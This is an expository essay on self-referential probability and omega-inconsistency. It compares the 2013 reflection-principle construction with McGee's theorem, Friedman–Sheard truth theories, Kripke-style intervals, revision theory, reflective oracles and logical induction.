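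Reflection axioms can themselves fail given A. P('G') is certain to be between 0.09 and 0.11, but the symbol P need only give this claim a value infinitesimally close to 1. The exceptions can have weight 0.5δ, and if the agent takes A in all of them, the claim has probability only 0.5 given A. The commenter who doubted in 2013 that the principle could simply be strengthened for such agents also made this point.

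He also considered a rule called playing chicken, under which the agent immediately takes any action that it assigns probability exactly 0 of taking. If ℙ gives "the agent takes A" probability 0, the rule makes it certain that P('the agent takes A') is not 0, since otherwise the agent would take A. P('the agent takes A') is then a positive infinitesimal, as it was for the sentence equivalent to "my probability is 0". This guarantees that the agent never divides by 0, but it doesn't make the ratio sensible. The rule lets us imagine the agent taking A only through a complete theory in which P('the agent takes A') = 0, and such a theory gives probability 0 to what happens in it.

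His alternative was to describe the decision by a function that gives the payoff of each action, and to have the agent choose the action whose payoff has the highest expected value under P, without conditioning on the action. In the example, the payoff of A is 10 if G is false, whatever the agent does, so its expected value is 10 × (1 − P('G')). This is infinitesimally close to 9, and the agent takes A.

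The method extends to games between several such agents, where each calculates its payoffs from the other players' actual choices. The commenter wrote that the choices then form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. He believed that every Nash equilibrium also arises from some assignment that obeys the reflection principle, though he had not yet worked through the proof carefully.

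Matching pennies shows how this can work in a game where no pair of definite choices is stable. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The first therefore shows heads if P('the second shows heads') is above 1/2, and tails if it is below. If ℙ gave "the second shows heads" a probability above 1/2, it would give probability 1 to the first showing heads, and therefore probability 1 to the second showing tails, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 fails in the same way, so the probability must be 1/2. A similar argument gives 1/2 for the first player. Game theory recommends the same probabilities. The infinitesimal uncertainty is useful here because it lets each player be unpredictable to the other while both know the probabilities to every decimal place.

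The drawback appears in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two identical agents each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q), which is 2q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so both agents defect and get 1 each. An agent that conditions on its own action could take into account that its copy will do the same, and compare 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting. The commenter did not want agents that defect in this case, and thought that applying the 2013 construction to decisions would require further insights.

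## Is omega-inconsistency special to this construction?

Omega-inconsistency appeared in theories of truth almost thirty years before the 2013 construction. McGee (1985), in *How truthlike can a predicate be?*, proved that a theory is omega-inconsistent if its truth predicate obeys four modest principles. The principles remain plausible if we read "true" as "has probability 1", so the theorem also applies to a large family of theories of probability. It does not apply to the 2013 construction, which violates one of the four principles and is omega-inconsistent for a different reason.

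### McGee's theorem

Let S be a theory that contains some elementary arithmetic and has a predicate for "is true". Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, is enough. McGee's principles are:

- The closure rule: if S proves φ, then S also proves that φ is true.
- The logic principle: S proves that if φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both true, then ψ is true.
- The consistency principle: S proves that φ and "not φ" are not both true.
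- The generalisation principle: S proves that if "n has F" is true for every natural number n, then "every natural number has F" is true.

Any such S is omega-inconsistent. The closure rule applies only to sentences that S proves, so it does not let us pass from φ to "φ is true" when we are merely supposing φ. Even together, McGee's principles are weaker than Tarski's requirement that φ be true exactly when φ holds. They lead only to omega-inconsistency, whereas Tarski's requirement leads to an ordinary contradiction. McGee noted that Saul Kripke had alluded to similar work by Harvey Friedman.

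Campbell-Moore gets the probability version by replacing "φ is true" with P('φ') = 1. The logic and consistency principles then follow from the ordinary rules of probability. The generalisation principle follows if S proves that P satisfies the Gaifman condition. The closure rule now requires that if S proves φ, it also proves P('φ') = 1.

### The proof

The proof uses a sentence γ about repeated claims of certainty. Let C₁ be "γ has probability 1", let C₂ be "C₁ has probability 1", let C₃ be "C₂ has probability 1", and so on. The sentence γ is equivalent to

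for some n, Cₙ fails.

A simple program can compute the code of Cₙ from n and the code of γ, so the language can express this condition, and the diagonal lemma supplies γ.

We first show that S proves γ. We reason inside S and suppose that γ is false, so every Cₙ holds.

1. C₂ says that C₁ has probability 1, C₃ says that C₂ does, and so on. Every Cₙ therefore has probability 1.
2. By the generalisation principle, "every Cₙ holds" has probability 1.
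3. S proves that "every Cₙ holds" implies "not γ". By the closure rule this implication has probability 1, and by the logic principle so does "not γ".
4. C₁ says that γ has probability 1, which contradicts the consistency principle.

So S proves γ, and therefore proves that some Cₙ fails. Since the closure rule applies to γ, S also proves C₁. Applying the rule again gives C₂, and so on. S therefore also proves each individual Cₙ, which makes it omega-inconsistent.

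The first half of the proof uses the closure rule once, for an implication that follows from arithmetic. The second half uses it arbitrarily many times, because deriving Cₙ from γ takes n applications.

Campbell-Moore uses the theorem to rule out a natural way of interpreting P. The interpretation uses a collection of possible worlds, each with the standard natural numbers. At each world an agent spreads its probability over the worlds, and P('φ') is the probability it gives to the worlds where φ is true. Suppose that all these distributions are countably additive. If φ is true at every world, then P('φ') is 1 at every world, so the set of sentences true at every world satisfies the closure rule. It also satisfies the generalisation principle, because the distributions are countably additive and the worlds have only standard numbers. By the theorem, this set would be omega-inconsistent, which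 is impossible if the worlds have standard numbers. So no values for P can fit the description.

This rules out every finite collection of worlds with standard numbers, because a probability distribution over finitely many worlds is countably additive. A single world can be ruled out more quickly. Each sentence has probability 1 if it is true there and 0 if it is not, so "has probability 1" satisfies Tarski's requirement and the liar paradox returns. Campbell-Moore leaves open whether a collection with distributions that are only finitely additive could work.

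### A theory that is right about arithmetic

McGee's theorem applies to FS, a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987. *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth* presents FS as one of two theories to which the theorem applies. FS extends PA with a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain the predicate. Under its axioms, truth commutes with the connectives and quantifiers. For example, "not φ" is true exactly when φ is not, and "every n has F" is true exactly when "n has F" is true for every n. FS has McGee's closure rule and the reverse rule, which derives φ from a proof that φ is true.

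The logic, consistency and generalisation principles all follow from these axioms, so FS is omega-inconsistent. Yet every sentence of pure arithmetic that it proves is true. We can show this by interpreting its truth predicate in stages, always keeping the standard numbers. At stage 0 the predicate applies to no sentence, and at each later stage it applies to exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before.

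The axioms of FS hold from stage 1 onwards. If φ is true from some stage onwards, then "φ is true" is true from the next stage onwards, so each use of the closure rule delays the starting point by at most one stage. A proof uses the rule only finitely many times, so its conclusion is true at all sufficiently late stages. (We can ignore the reverse rule, since FS proves the same arithmetical sentences without it.) A sentence of pure arithmetic has its actual truth value at every stage. FS therefore proves no false arithmetical sentence, including 0 = 1.

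For the sentence γ, with "true" in place of "has probability 1", the stages look like this.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | false | true | true | true |
| C₂ | false | false | true | true |
| C₃ | false | false | false | true |
| C₄ | false | false | false | false |
| γ | true | true | true | true |

At stage k, the claims C₁ to Cₖ hold and Cₖ₊₁ fails, so the number k + 1 makes γ true. Each Cₙ is true from stage n onwards, but they are never all true at the same stage. In the limit model we can build from these stages, the number that makes γ true is greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on.

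FS is omega-inconsistent, but unlike PA plus "PA is inconsistent", it proves no false arithmetical sentences. It also proves some true ones that PA cannot. Because its induction axioms cover the truth predicate, it can prove that every theorem of PA is true, and therefore that PA is consistent. By contrast, an assignment that obeys the reflection principle can give PA probability 1 and still be wrong about arithmetic.

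### Why the theorem does not cover the 2013 construction

Let S be the probability-one theory of an assignment ℙ that satisfies the reflection principle, and read "true" as "has probability 1". The closure rule then says that if ℙ(φ) = 1, the sentence P('φ') = 1 also has probability 1. This rule fails for the endpoint sentence G, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1, because ℙ(G) = 1 but the sentence P('G') = 1 has probability 0.

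No repair of ℙ could restore the exact rule, because P('G') = 1 contradicts G. ℙ does satisfy a weaker rule: if φ has probability 1, then so does P('φ') > 1 − 1/n, for each ordinary positive n. Campbell-Moore describes a system by Hannes Leitgeb with a similar weakened rule for its probability symbol. Leitgeb's system is still omega-inconsistent, because it also has a truth predicate that satisfies the exact rule and the other principles.

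The weaker rule is not enough for McGee's proof. The assignment gives γ probability 1 by the same argument as for G, since γ follows if C₁ fails. But the weaker rule does not let us derive C₁ from γ, because P('γ') may be less than 1 by an infinitesimal. In that case, C₁ fails and the ordinary number 1 makes γ true. If the starting axioms do not mention P, some assignment that obeys the reflection principle gives this case probability 1. So γ alone does not show that the probability-one theory is omega-inconsistent.

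The theorem still does not apply to the construction if we read "true" as "has probability above 0.99". The closure rule holds under this reading, because the reflection principle makes P('φ') > 0.99 certain whenever ℙ(φ) is 1, but the logic principle fails. If φ and "if φ, then ψ" each have probability 0.992, the probability of ψ can be as low as 0.984. The generalisation principle fails too. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket loses with probability 0.999, but the probability that every ticket loses is 0. Reading "true" as "has a probability infinitesimally close to 1" would avoid the problem with the logic principle, but the language cannot express that condition.

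Proving that ℙ is omega-inconsistent therefore requires a separate sentence, H, which says that H's own probability is below 1 − 1/(n+1) for some n. The two sentences lead to similar results under different assumptions.

| | γ | H |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the sentence's own probability | Some level of repeated certainty fails | The probability is below one of the thresholds 0, 1/2, 2/3, ... |
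| Why the theory contains the sentence | McGee's four principles | The reflection principle |
| Why the theory denies each instance | Repeated use of the exact closure rule | One use of the reflection principle for each threshold |
| Generalisation principle for P | Required | Not required |

The stages also differ. In the table for γ, the predicate can either apply or not apply to each sentence, so every probability can be 0 or 1, and each stage adds one more level of repeated certainty. For H, the stages keep the first level while P('H') moves closer to 1. Infinitesimals are therefore essential to how ℙ avoids contradiction, but a theory can be omega-inconsistent without them.

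The exact closure rule also connects McGee's result to the obstacle that motivated the 2013 paper. In *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, Stern (2017) derives the result from Löb's theorem and acknowledges that Leitgeb made essentially the same point in 2001. Call a sentence ω-true if it is true, it is true that it is true, and so on. If S may also use the omega rule, ω-truth satisfies the conditions that Löb's theorem places on provability. The theorem then says that if S proves "if 0 = 1 is ω-true, then 0 = 1", S also proves 0 = 1. S does prove this if-then sentence, because the consistency principle rules out that 0 = 1 is even true. So S is inconsistent with the omega rule added.

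Stern concludes that McGee's theorem is a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The slack in the reflection principle blocks both the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem and McGee's proof. It does not prevent omega-inconsistency, however, because H expresses that slack as a claim about numbers.

### Two axiom systems for probability

McGee's theorem applies directly to one of the two axiom systems of Cieśliński and colleagues. Both systems use classical logic, and they share these rules:

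- Every value is between 0 and 1.
- The values of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the values of φ and ψ, minus the value of "φ and ψ".
- "φ or ψ" is at least as probable as φ and at least as probable as ψ.
- A purely mathematical sentence has probability 1 exactly when it holds.
- From a proof of φ, one may infer that φ has probability 1.

The finitely additive system, RKf, uses rational numbers as probabilities. The infinitely additive system, RKσ, uses real numbers because it needs limits, and it adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom about P.

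The last rule on the list is McGee's closure rule, and Cieśliński and colleagues had to choose between it and a second principle, "if φ has probability 1, then φ". The two contradict each other when applied to G. If P('G') = 1, the second principle gives G, and therefore P('G') < 1, so P('G') cannot be 1. This proves G, and the closure rule then gives P('G') = 1. They argue that the choice is easier for probability than for truth, where either principle is hard to give up. The closure rule is close to the standard axiom that gives probability 1 to necessary truths. But it seems reasonable to give probability 1 to a simple observation as well, even though it is not a necessary truth, so probability 1 need not guarantee truth.

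RKσ satisfies all of McGee's principles and is therefore omega-inconsistent. To verify the generalisation principle, suppose each number has F with probability 1. Then, by induction, "one of 0, ..., n lacks F" has probability 0 for every n. The limit of these values is 0, so by the Gaifman axiom "some n lacks F" has probability 0 and "every n has F" has probability 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues give a second proof, which translates FS into RKσ by reading "true" as "has probability 1". They first restrict the probabilities to 0 and 1, which RKσ allows. RKσ therefore inherits the omega-inconsistency and the arithmetical strength of FS. It is still consistent, and all its purely mathematical theorems are true. They prove its consistency in the same way as for FS, using models of the parts of the system that use the closure rule only a limited number of times.

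The stages for FS also show how RKσ differs from ℙ on G, the simplest self-referential sentence. If every sentence starts with probability 0, G is true at even stages and false at odd ones. RKσ can prove neither G nor its negation, because its theorems must be true at all sufficiently late stages, whereas ℙ(G) must be 1.

Cieśliński and colleagues recommend RKf as the framework for studying disputed principles about probability because it has a model with the standard numbers and is therefore omega-consistent. They reject RKσ for being omega-inconsistent, which they consider almost as bad as being inconsistent. RKf also proves no mathematics beyond its background theory. They add that philosophers have long been sceptical about infinite additivity for degrees of belief. This supports their choice less than it may seem, because the traditional dispute is about countable additivity, which does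 not by itself imply the Gaifman condition.

Even RKf, which has the closure rule for sentences it proves, becomes inconsistent if we add the self-knowledge axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". Suppose that P('G') is 1. By the axiom, the sentence P('G') = 1 also has probability 1. That sentence implies "not G", so "not G" also has probability 1, which contradicts the rule for negation. So P('G') is below 1, which proves G. The closure rule then gives P('G') = 1, a contradiction.

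RKf cannot consistently prove its own closure rule in general form either. Let S be RKf or an extension of it with the same rule, and suppose that S proves "every sentence that S proves has probability 1". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "S proves D, but D does not have probability 1". S refutes D, because D contradicts the general claim. By the closure rule, S then proves that D has probability 0. From this and the general claim, S proves that it does not prove D. A theory that proves that it does not prove some sentence also proves its own consistency, so S is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. ℙ has a similar problem with inner reflection.

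Cieśliński and colleagues construct their standard model for RKf from the stages for FS. They collect every sentence that is true from some stage onwards and extend the collection to a complete consistent theory. Sentences in that theory get probability 1 and the rest get 0, while the numbers remain standard. Since γ is true at every stage and each Cₙ is true from stage n onwards, all these sentences have probability 1 in the model. That makes every Cₙ true there, so γ is false even though it has probability 1. "Every Cₙ holds" is true but has probability 0, although each of its instances has probability 1.

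The values of P in this model therefore violate the Gaifman condition, and the sentences with probability 1 form an omega-inconsistent set. Campbell-Moore proves a similar result for limits of sequences in which each sentence's probability is the frequency with which it has been true so far. RKf itself avoids omega-inconsistency because γ is false in its standard model and so is not one of its theorems. Someone can accept RKf without accepting every sentence to which such a model gives probability 1. Similarly, someone can accept PA and the reflection axioms of the 2013 construction without accepting H.

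## Which constructions keep a standard model, and what do they give up?

If a coherent assignment obeys the reflection principle, no model with the standard numbers satisfies every sentence that the assignment gives probability 1, so keeping the standard numbers requires changing something else. Four constructions do this, and what each gives up is clearest from how it treats the threshold sentence G for 1/2, which is equivalent to P('G') < 1/2. In the 2013 construction, G has probability exactly 1/2.

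### Intervals in place of single values

In Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, we first evaluate sentences that don't mention truth, such as "0 = 0", and then work outwards to sentences that do, such as "'0 = 0' is true". The liar sentence never gets a value this way, because we would need its value before we could start. Campbell-Moore extends the method to probability.

She again uses possible worlds with the standard numbers, at each of which an agent spreads probability over the worlds. In her example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Somebody draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent gives probability 1/2 to the world where it is blue and 1/2 to the world where it is red. The first round of evaluation makes "the ball is blue" true at the blue world and false at the other two. The second round makes "the probability of blue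 is 1/2" true at the blue and red worlds, and the third makes it true there that this claim has probability 1. Later rounds never change a value that an earlier round assigned, so the process must eventually reach a fixed point, where another round adds nothing. (It may take more rounds than there are natural numbers.)

Some sentences still have no truth value at some worlds. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/3 to each of three worlds, and ψ is true at one, false at another and undetermined at the third. The probability of ψ is then the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, so "ψ has probability at least 0.3" is true, "ψ has probability at least 0.7" is false, and "ψ has probability at least 0.5" has no truth value.

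G starts with no truth value at any world. It becomes true at a world only if the agent there gives probability greater than 1/2 to worlds where G is already false, and it becomes false only if the agent gives at least 1/2 to worlds where G is already true. No such worlds exist at the start, so G remains undetermined in every round, and its probability is the whole interval from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.01 or 0.99 gives the same interval, so the construction loses the information about the threshold that the probabilities in the 2013 assignment reflect.

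Starting the process with some values already in place can lead to a different fixed point. Suppose the agent at each of two worlds is certain that she is at the other, and let G be true at world 1 and false at world 2. At world 1 she gives G probability 0, so G is true there, and at world 2 she gives it probability 1, so it is false there. But this agent is completely wrong about her own probabilities. An agent who is certain of her own probabilities gives all her weight to worlds where they are the same, and G must have the same value at all of those worlds. If G were true at all of them, its probability would be 1 and it would be false. If it were false at all of them, its probability would be 0 and it would be true. So for her, every consistent fixed point gives G the interval from 0 to 1.

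Some rules of probability also fail. In the three-valued logic that Campbell-Moore uses, "φ or ψ" is true only if one of its parts is. "G or not G" therefore has no value, and the lower end of its interval is 0 although it is a logical truth. Similarly, the interval for the contradiction "G and not G" has an upper end of 1. These failures affect only sentences that never receive a truth value. "0 = 0 or G" has probability 1, and so does every ordinary logical truth about the urn.

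As a last step, Campbell-Moore builds a classical, two-valued model in which "φ is true" and "φ has probability at least a" are false whenever the evaluation left them undetermined. Let G′ be the variant of G equivalent to "it is not the case that G′ has probability at least 1/2", a wording that would mean the same as G's if probabilities were single values. Both sentences have the interval from 0 to 1. In the classical model G is false, because the upper end of its interval is not below 1/2, but G′ is true, because the lower end of its interval is not at least 1/2.

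G′ also shows how the construction avoids McGee's theorem. If no round gives G′ a value, G′ is true in the classical model at every world, but "G′ has probability 1" is true at none. McGee's closure rule therefore fails, since it would require "G′ has probability 1" to be true whenever G′ is true at every world.

The self-knowledge principle needs rewording for the same reason. Consider the version "if φ does not have probability at least 1/2, then it is certain that φ does not have probability at least 1/2". For G′ the condition holds, but the conclusion would give G′ probability 1, so the principle fails. Campbell-Moore changes the condition to "if it is *true* that φ does not have probability at least 1/2". G′ does not meet this condition, because an undetermined sentence does not count as true. The reworded principle holds for every sentence, provided that the agent at each world is certain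 of her own probabilities. Campbell-Moore defends the change, which might seem just to exempt the awkward cases, by arguing that moving between a sentence and its name is the job of a truth predicate and that a principle about probability should not do it too.

In return, the natural numbers stay standard because every world has them from the start. If the agents' distributions are countably additive, the Gaifman condition holds for both the lower and upper ends of the intervals, because an existence claim is true at a world only if one of its instances is true there.

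Campbell-Moore also gives axioms for these models. Her completeness theorem shows that, with the omega rule added, the axioms prove exactly the sentences that are true in all of the classical models. It also implies that her construction produces every model that has the standard numbers and satisfies all the system's theorems. Even with the omega rule, the axioms fix only which sentences are true, and a model with extra numbers can satisfy exactly the same sentences, as she notes in a footnote. Without the rule, the system is still sound, but the theorem does not show that it is complete.

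A computer also cannot produce the probabilities, even as limits of computable guesses, because every sentence of pure arithmetic gets probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

### Recomputing the probabilities

One can keep single values and classical logic by giving up a fixed interpretation of P. The revision theory of truth, which Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed independently, starts with an arbitrary interpretation of "true", checks which sentences hold under it, uses the result as the next interpretation, and repeats. Campbell-Moore adapts this to probability in two ways. In one, which extends work by Leitgeb, a sentence's new probability is the proportion of earlier stages at which it was true.

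If P('G') starts at 0, the stages go as follows.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P('G') | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| G | true | false | false | true | false | true | false | true |

At stage 4, for instance, G has been true at two of the four earlier stages. From stage 2 onwards, P('G') is exactly 1/2 at even stages and approaches 1/2 from below at odd stages.

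The process continues past the finite stages to a limit stage, ω. Campbell-Moore's rule is that if a property holds from some stage onwards, stage ω must have it too, as long as the property is of a kind that limits preserve. Limits preserve "at most 1/2" but not "below 1/2", since 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on are all below 1/2 but their limit is 1/2. The rule gives P('G') the value 1/2 at stage ω, so G is false there. The counting then restarts from ω, and the next values are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and so on, which again approach 1/2.

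Stage ω and the 2013 assignment give similar probabilities to claims about G. At stage ω, "P('G') < 1/2" has probability 1/2, because it held at half of the stages in the long run. "P('G') = 1/2" also has probability 1/2, and every claim that places P('G') in an interval around 1/2 has probability 1. But stage ω has only the standard numbers, and P('G') is exactly 1/2 there. The uncertainty about whether P('G') is below 1/2 comes from the way the stages alternate, so it doesn't require infinitesimals.

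This agreement with the reflection principle depends on the values converging, and for some sentences they do not. Campbell-Moore describes a sentence δ that is true if P('δ') is below 0.4, false if P('δ') is above 0.6, and otherwise keeps its truth value from the stage before. So δ stays true until its frequency passes 0.6, then stays false until the frequency drops below 0.4, and this cycle repeats forever. Each swing ends at a stage about one and a half times as late as the stage where it began. The limit rule allows infinitely many values for P('δ') at stage ω, including 0.5. If we choose 0.5, the reflection principle would require probability 1 for "P('δ') is between 0.49 and 0.51". That claim was true at only about a tenth of the stages, so its probability is far below 1.

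The Gaifman condition holds at any stage that directly follows another, because P is then an average over finitely many models with the standard numbers, each of which satisfies the condition. At every limit stage it fails, and by the largest possible amount. Campbell-Moore proves this with McGee's sentence γ, with "true" in place of "has probability 1". Each of the claims C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on holds at every stage from some point on, and so does γ, so the limit stage gives all of them probability 1. But γ is equivalent to the claim that one of the others fails. So the model at stage ω is itself standard, but the sentences with probability 1 at that stage have no standard model. Anybody who objects to the 2013 construction because of the sentences to which it gives probability 1 has the same objection here.

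The other drawback is that no stage is the correct one. Recomputing always changes something, since γ and sentences like G never stabilize. The limit stages are the best candidates because they give φ and "φ is true" the same probability, a property that Leitgeb particularly wanted. But each limit stage involves an arbitrary choice, as with δ, and the proof that a suitable choice exists uses a form of the axiom of choice.

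Counting stages also cannot represent ordinary uncertainty, because whether a coin lands heads does not change from stage to stage. "The coin lands heads" therefore has a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1 at every stage after stage 0. Campbell-Moore's other version avoids this by bringing back the possible worlds. The new probability of a sentence at a world is the weight that the agent there gives to worlds where the sentence was true at the previous stage. With a single world, P('G') then alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. The limit rule above would make it 0 or 1 at stage ω, because it was 0 or 1 at every earlier stage. A weaker rule, which takes a generalised average of the earlier values, makes it 1/2. This rule also allows φ and "φ is true" to have the same probability at limit stages, which is impossible under the stronger rule for sentences such as the liar.

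### Random answers at the threshold

A reflective oracle replaces sentences with programs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, wanted a foundation for game theory in which each player is a program that can reason about the other players' programs. If every program simulated the others, none of them would finish. They therefore let the programs consult an imaginary device O, which takes a program M and a fraction p and returns 1 or 0. M may toss coins and may consult O itself. For any program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the device must satisfy two conditions:

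- if M outputs 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) is certain to be 0.

When the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any bias. Each call is independent of the others.

The counterpart of G is a program M that calls O(M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the result. Let q be the probability that O returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, O would always return 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, O would always return 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q is 1/2 and M outputs 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the same steps give q = 0.7, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

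The reflection principle gives threshold sentences these same values, by nearly the same reasoning, but the probability has a different source. In the 2013 construction, "below 1/2" has probability 1/2 because P('G') is smaller than 1/2 by an infinitesimal in half of the models, by weight. Here the probability is the frequency with which a device returns one answer, so a program that queries the device twice with the same question will get two different answers half the time.

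The oracle also never has to give a false answer about such programs. Fallenstein and colleagues read the answer 1 as "at least p" and the answer 0 as "at most p", and both are correct when the probability is exactly p. In the endpoint case, a program outputs 1 if O answers that the program's probability of outputting 1 is at most 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. If that probability were below 1, O would always answer "at most 1" and the program would always output 1, a contradiction. So the probability is 1 and O always answers "at most 1", which is true. The endpoint sentence, however, states that its own probability is below 1, and it is false although the 2013 assignment assigns it probability 1. The oracle avoids this problem because none of its answers means "strictly below".

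Reflective oracles don't require nonstandard numbers. The programs are finite, the probabilities are real numbers, and a version of Kakutani's theorem shows that such oracles exist. But they restrict which questions one can ask, because the questions are about programs rather than arbitrary sentences. To check whether some number has F, a program has to search for one, and the search may never end.

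We can see the effect by turning the omega-inconsistency sentence H into a program. It goes through the thresholds 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., asks O about itself at each one, and outputs 1 as soon as O answers 0. The program may run for ever, so the two conditions above do not cover it. Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof nevertheless gives every program a value between the probability that it outputs 1 and the probability that it does not output 0, and O's answers follow these values. If our program's value were below 1, it would be below one of the thresholds. O would then answer 0 at that threshold or an earlier one, and the program would be certain to output 1, so its value would be 1, a contradiction. The value is therefore 1, so O answers 1 at every threshold and the program runs for ever without output.

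So the oracle treats the program as certain to output 1, although the program never outputs anything. This is the same gap between an existence claim and its instances, but without nonstandard numbers, and it also lets the oracle's agents put off pressing the button forever. It is debatable whether this counts as an error, because an oracle has to answer something about a program that never halts, and its answer only has to fit the outputs that the program does produce.

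The conditions also leave some answers open. A program M that queries O(M, 1/2) and returns the answer unchanged can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, just like a sentence that affirms its own probability. This freedom is useful for games. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents relying on a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

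No program can compute the oracle, since it would have to separate all programs that output 1 from all that output 0 and still give an answer about those that never halt. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates an earlier theorem that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a sequence of computable guesses converges to it, and extends the theorem from programs that output 0s and 1s to programs with larger alphabets. The "grain of truth" in the title is the probability that a player who learns by updating on evidence must give at the start to the truth about the other players. This is hard to arrange when those players are just as complex and are modelling the first player in turn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses reflective oracles to solve the same problem for agents that also predict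 their own future actions, and adds its own variant, the reflective universal inductor.

### Errors that shrink with time

The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues is computable, but far too slow for practical use. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1 for finitely many sentences, which serve as its probabilities for them. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A second program lists the theorems of a starting theory such as PA, a few more each day. The prices must prevent any efficiently computable trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

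The price on day n is computed, so arithmetic can express claims about it. For each n, let Gₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of Gₙ on day n is below 1/2". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of Gₙ on day n converges to 1/2 as n grows, and that if 1/2 is replaced in these sentences by any other fraction between 0 and 1, the price converges to that fraction.

Suppose the price of Gₙ on day n were below 0.49 for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until the list of theorems settles whether Gₙ is true, and then do the same on the next such day. Each Gₙ it buys is true because its price was below 1/2, so each share costs less than 0.49 and pays 1. The trader's profits grow without limit, although it never risks more than one share at a time. If the price were above 0.51 infinitely often, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. So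 the price must eventually stay between 0.49 and 0.51, and the same argument works for any margin around 1/2.

A trader who bought below 1/2 and sold at 1/2 or above could exploit every possible price. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such strategies by requiring the amount traded to vary continuously with the price. A trader may buy one share at 0.49 and gradually less as the price rises to 0.5, but may not switch abruptly from buying to selling. With this restriction, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (a simpler relative of Kakutani's) guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm searches for fractions close enough to them. Continuity, like the open intervals in the reflection principle, prevents anything from depending on an exact comparison.

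Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner and asks how confident you are that at ten o'clock tomorrow you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. As ten o'clock approaches, any leaning towards "true" raises your confidence and makes the claim false, while any leaning towards "false" makes it true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will measure it as below 80%.

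Every Gₙ has an ordinary truth value, which anyone can find by running the algorithm up to day n. After that day, the price of Gₙ moves towards 0 or 1 as the list of theorems grows to include Gₙ or its negation. The price on day n may be too low by an ordinary fraction, such as a millionth, but not by an infinitesimal. The theorem does not establish how quickly the errors shrink.

A second result corresponds to the reflection principle. If the price of a sentence on day n lies between a and b, and not too near either, then the price on the same day of the claim "this price lies between a and b" is close to 1. If the price lies outside the interval, and not too near it, the price of the claim is close to 0. The required distance from the endpoints shrinks to zero in both cases as n grows.

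The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent assignment, ℙ∞. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ℙ∞ gives probability 1 only to theorems of the starting theory and probability 0 only to sentences that the theory refutes. If the starting theory is PA, every sentence with probability 1 is true of the standard numbers, so the probability-one theory is omega-consistent.

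The Gaifman condition still fails. PA does not refute "PA is inconsistent", so this sentence has a positive probability, although each particular number has probability 0 of coding a proof of 0 = 1. No limit of computable guesses can satisfy the condition, because ℙ∞ would have to be right about all of arithmetic. But the failure is milder than in the 2013 assignment, which gives probability 1 to the existence of a witness and probability 0 to each particular number being one. ℙ∞ leaves it uncertain whether a witness exists.

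The tradeoff is that ℙ∞ does not obey the reflection principle. Since its values are limits of computable prices, a formula of arithmetic can define them. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "the limiting price of E is below 1". If ℙ∞ obeyed the reflection principle for its own definition, E would have probability 1, as every endpoint sentence does. E would then be a theorem of PA and therefore true, so its limiting price would be below 1, which contradicts its having probability 1. So what the algorithm learns about its own prices on each day does not carry over to the limit.

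The threshold sentence about the limiting price, equivalent to "my limiting price is below 1/2", is a less precise example of the same thing. PA can neither prove nor refute it, because a proof would make its limiting price 1 and the sentence false, while a refutation would make its limiting price 0 and the sentence true. Its probability under ℙ∞ is therefore strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem about Gₙ does not establish that this probability is 1/2, because it covers only the price on a particular day.

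### How the constructions compare

The table's revision column describes a limit stage of the version that counts stages. The computability row concerns what an idealised computer could do, not what is practical.

| | 2013 construction | Kripke-style intervals | Revision | Reflective oracle | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold case for 1/2 | 1/2 | From 0 to 1, if the agent knows her own probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2, by random answers | Approaches 1/2 |
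| Single values | Yes | Only for some sentences | Yes, but they change from stage to stage | Yes, for programs that halt | Yes, but they change from day to day |
| Classical logic | Yes | In the final model, but not for what has probability 1 | Yes | Yes, but it deals with programs, not sentences | In the limit |
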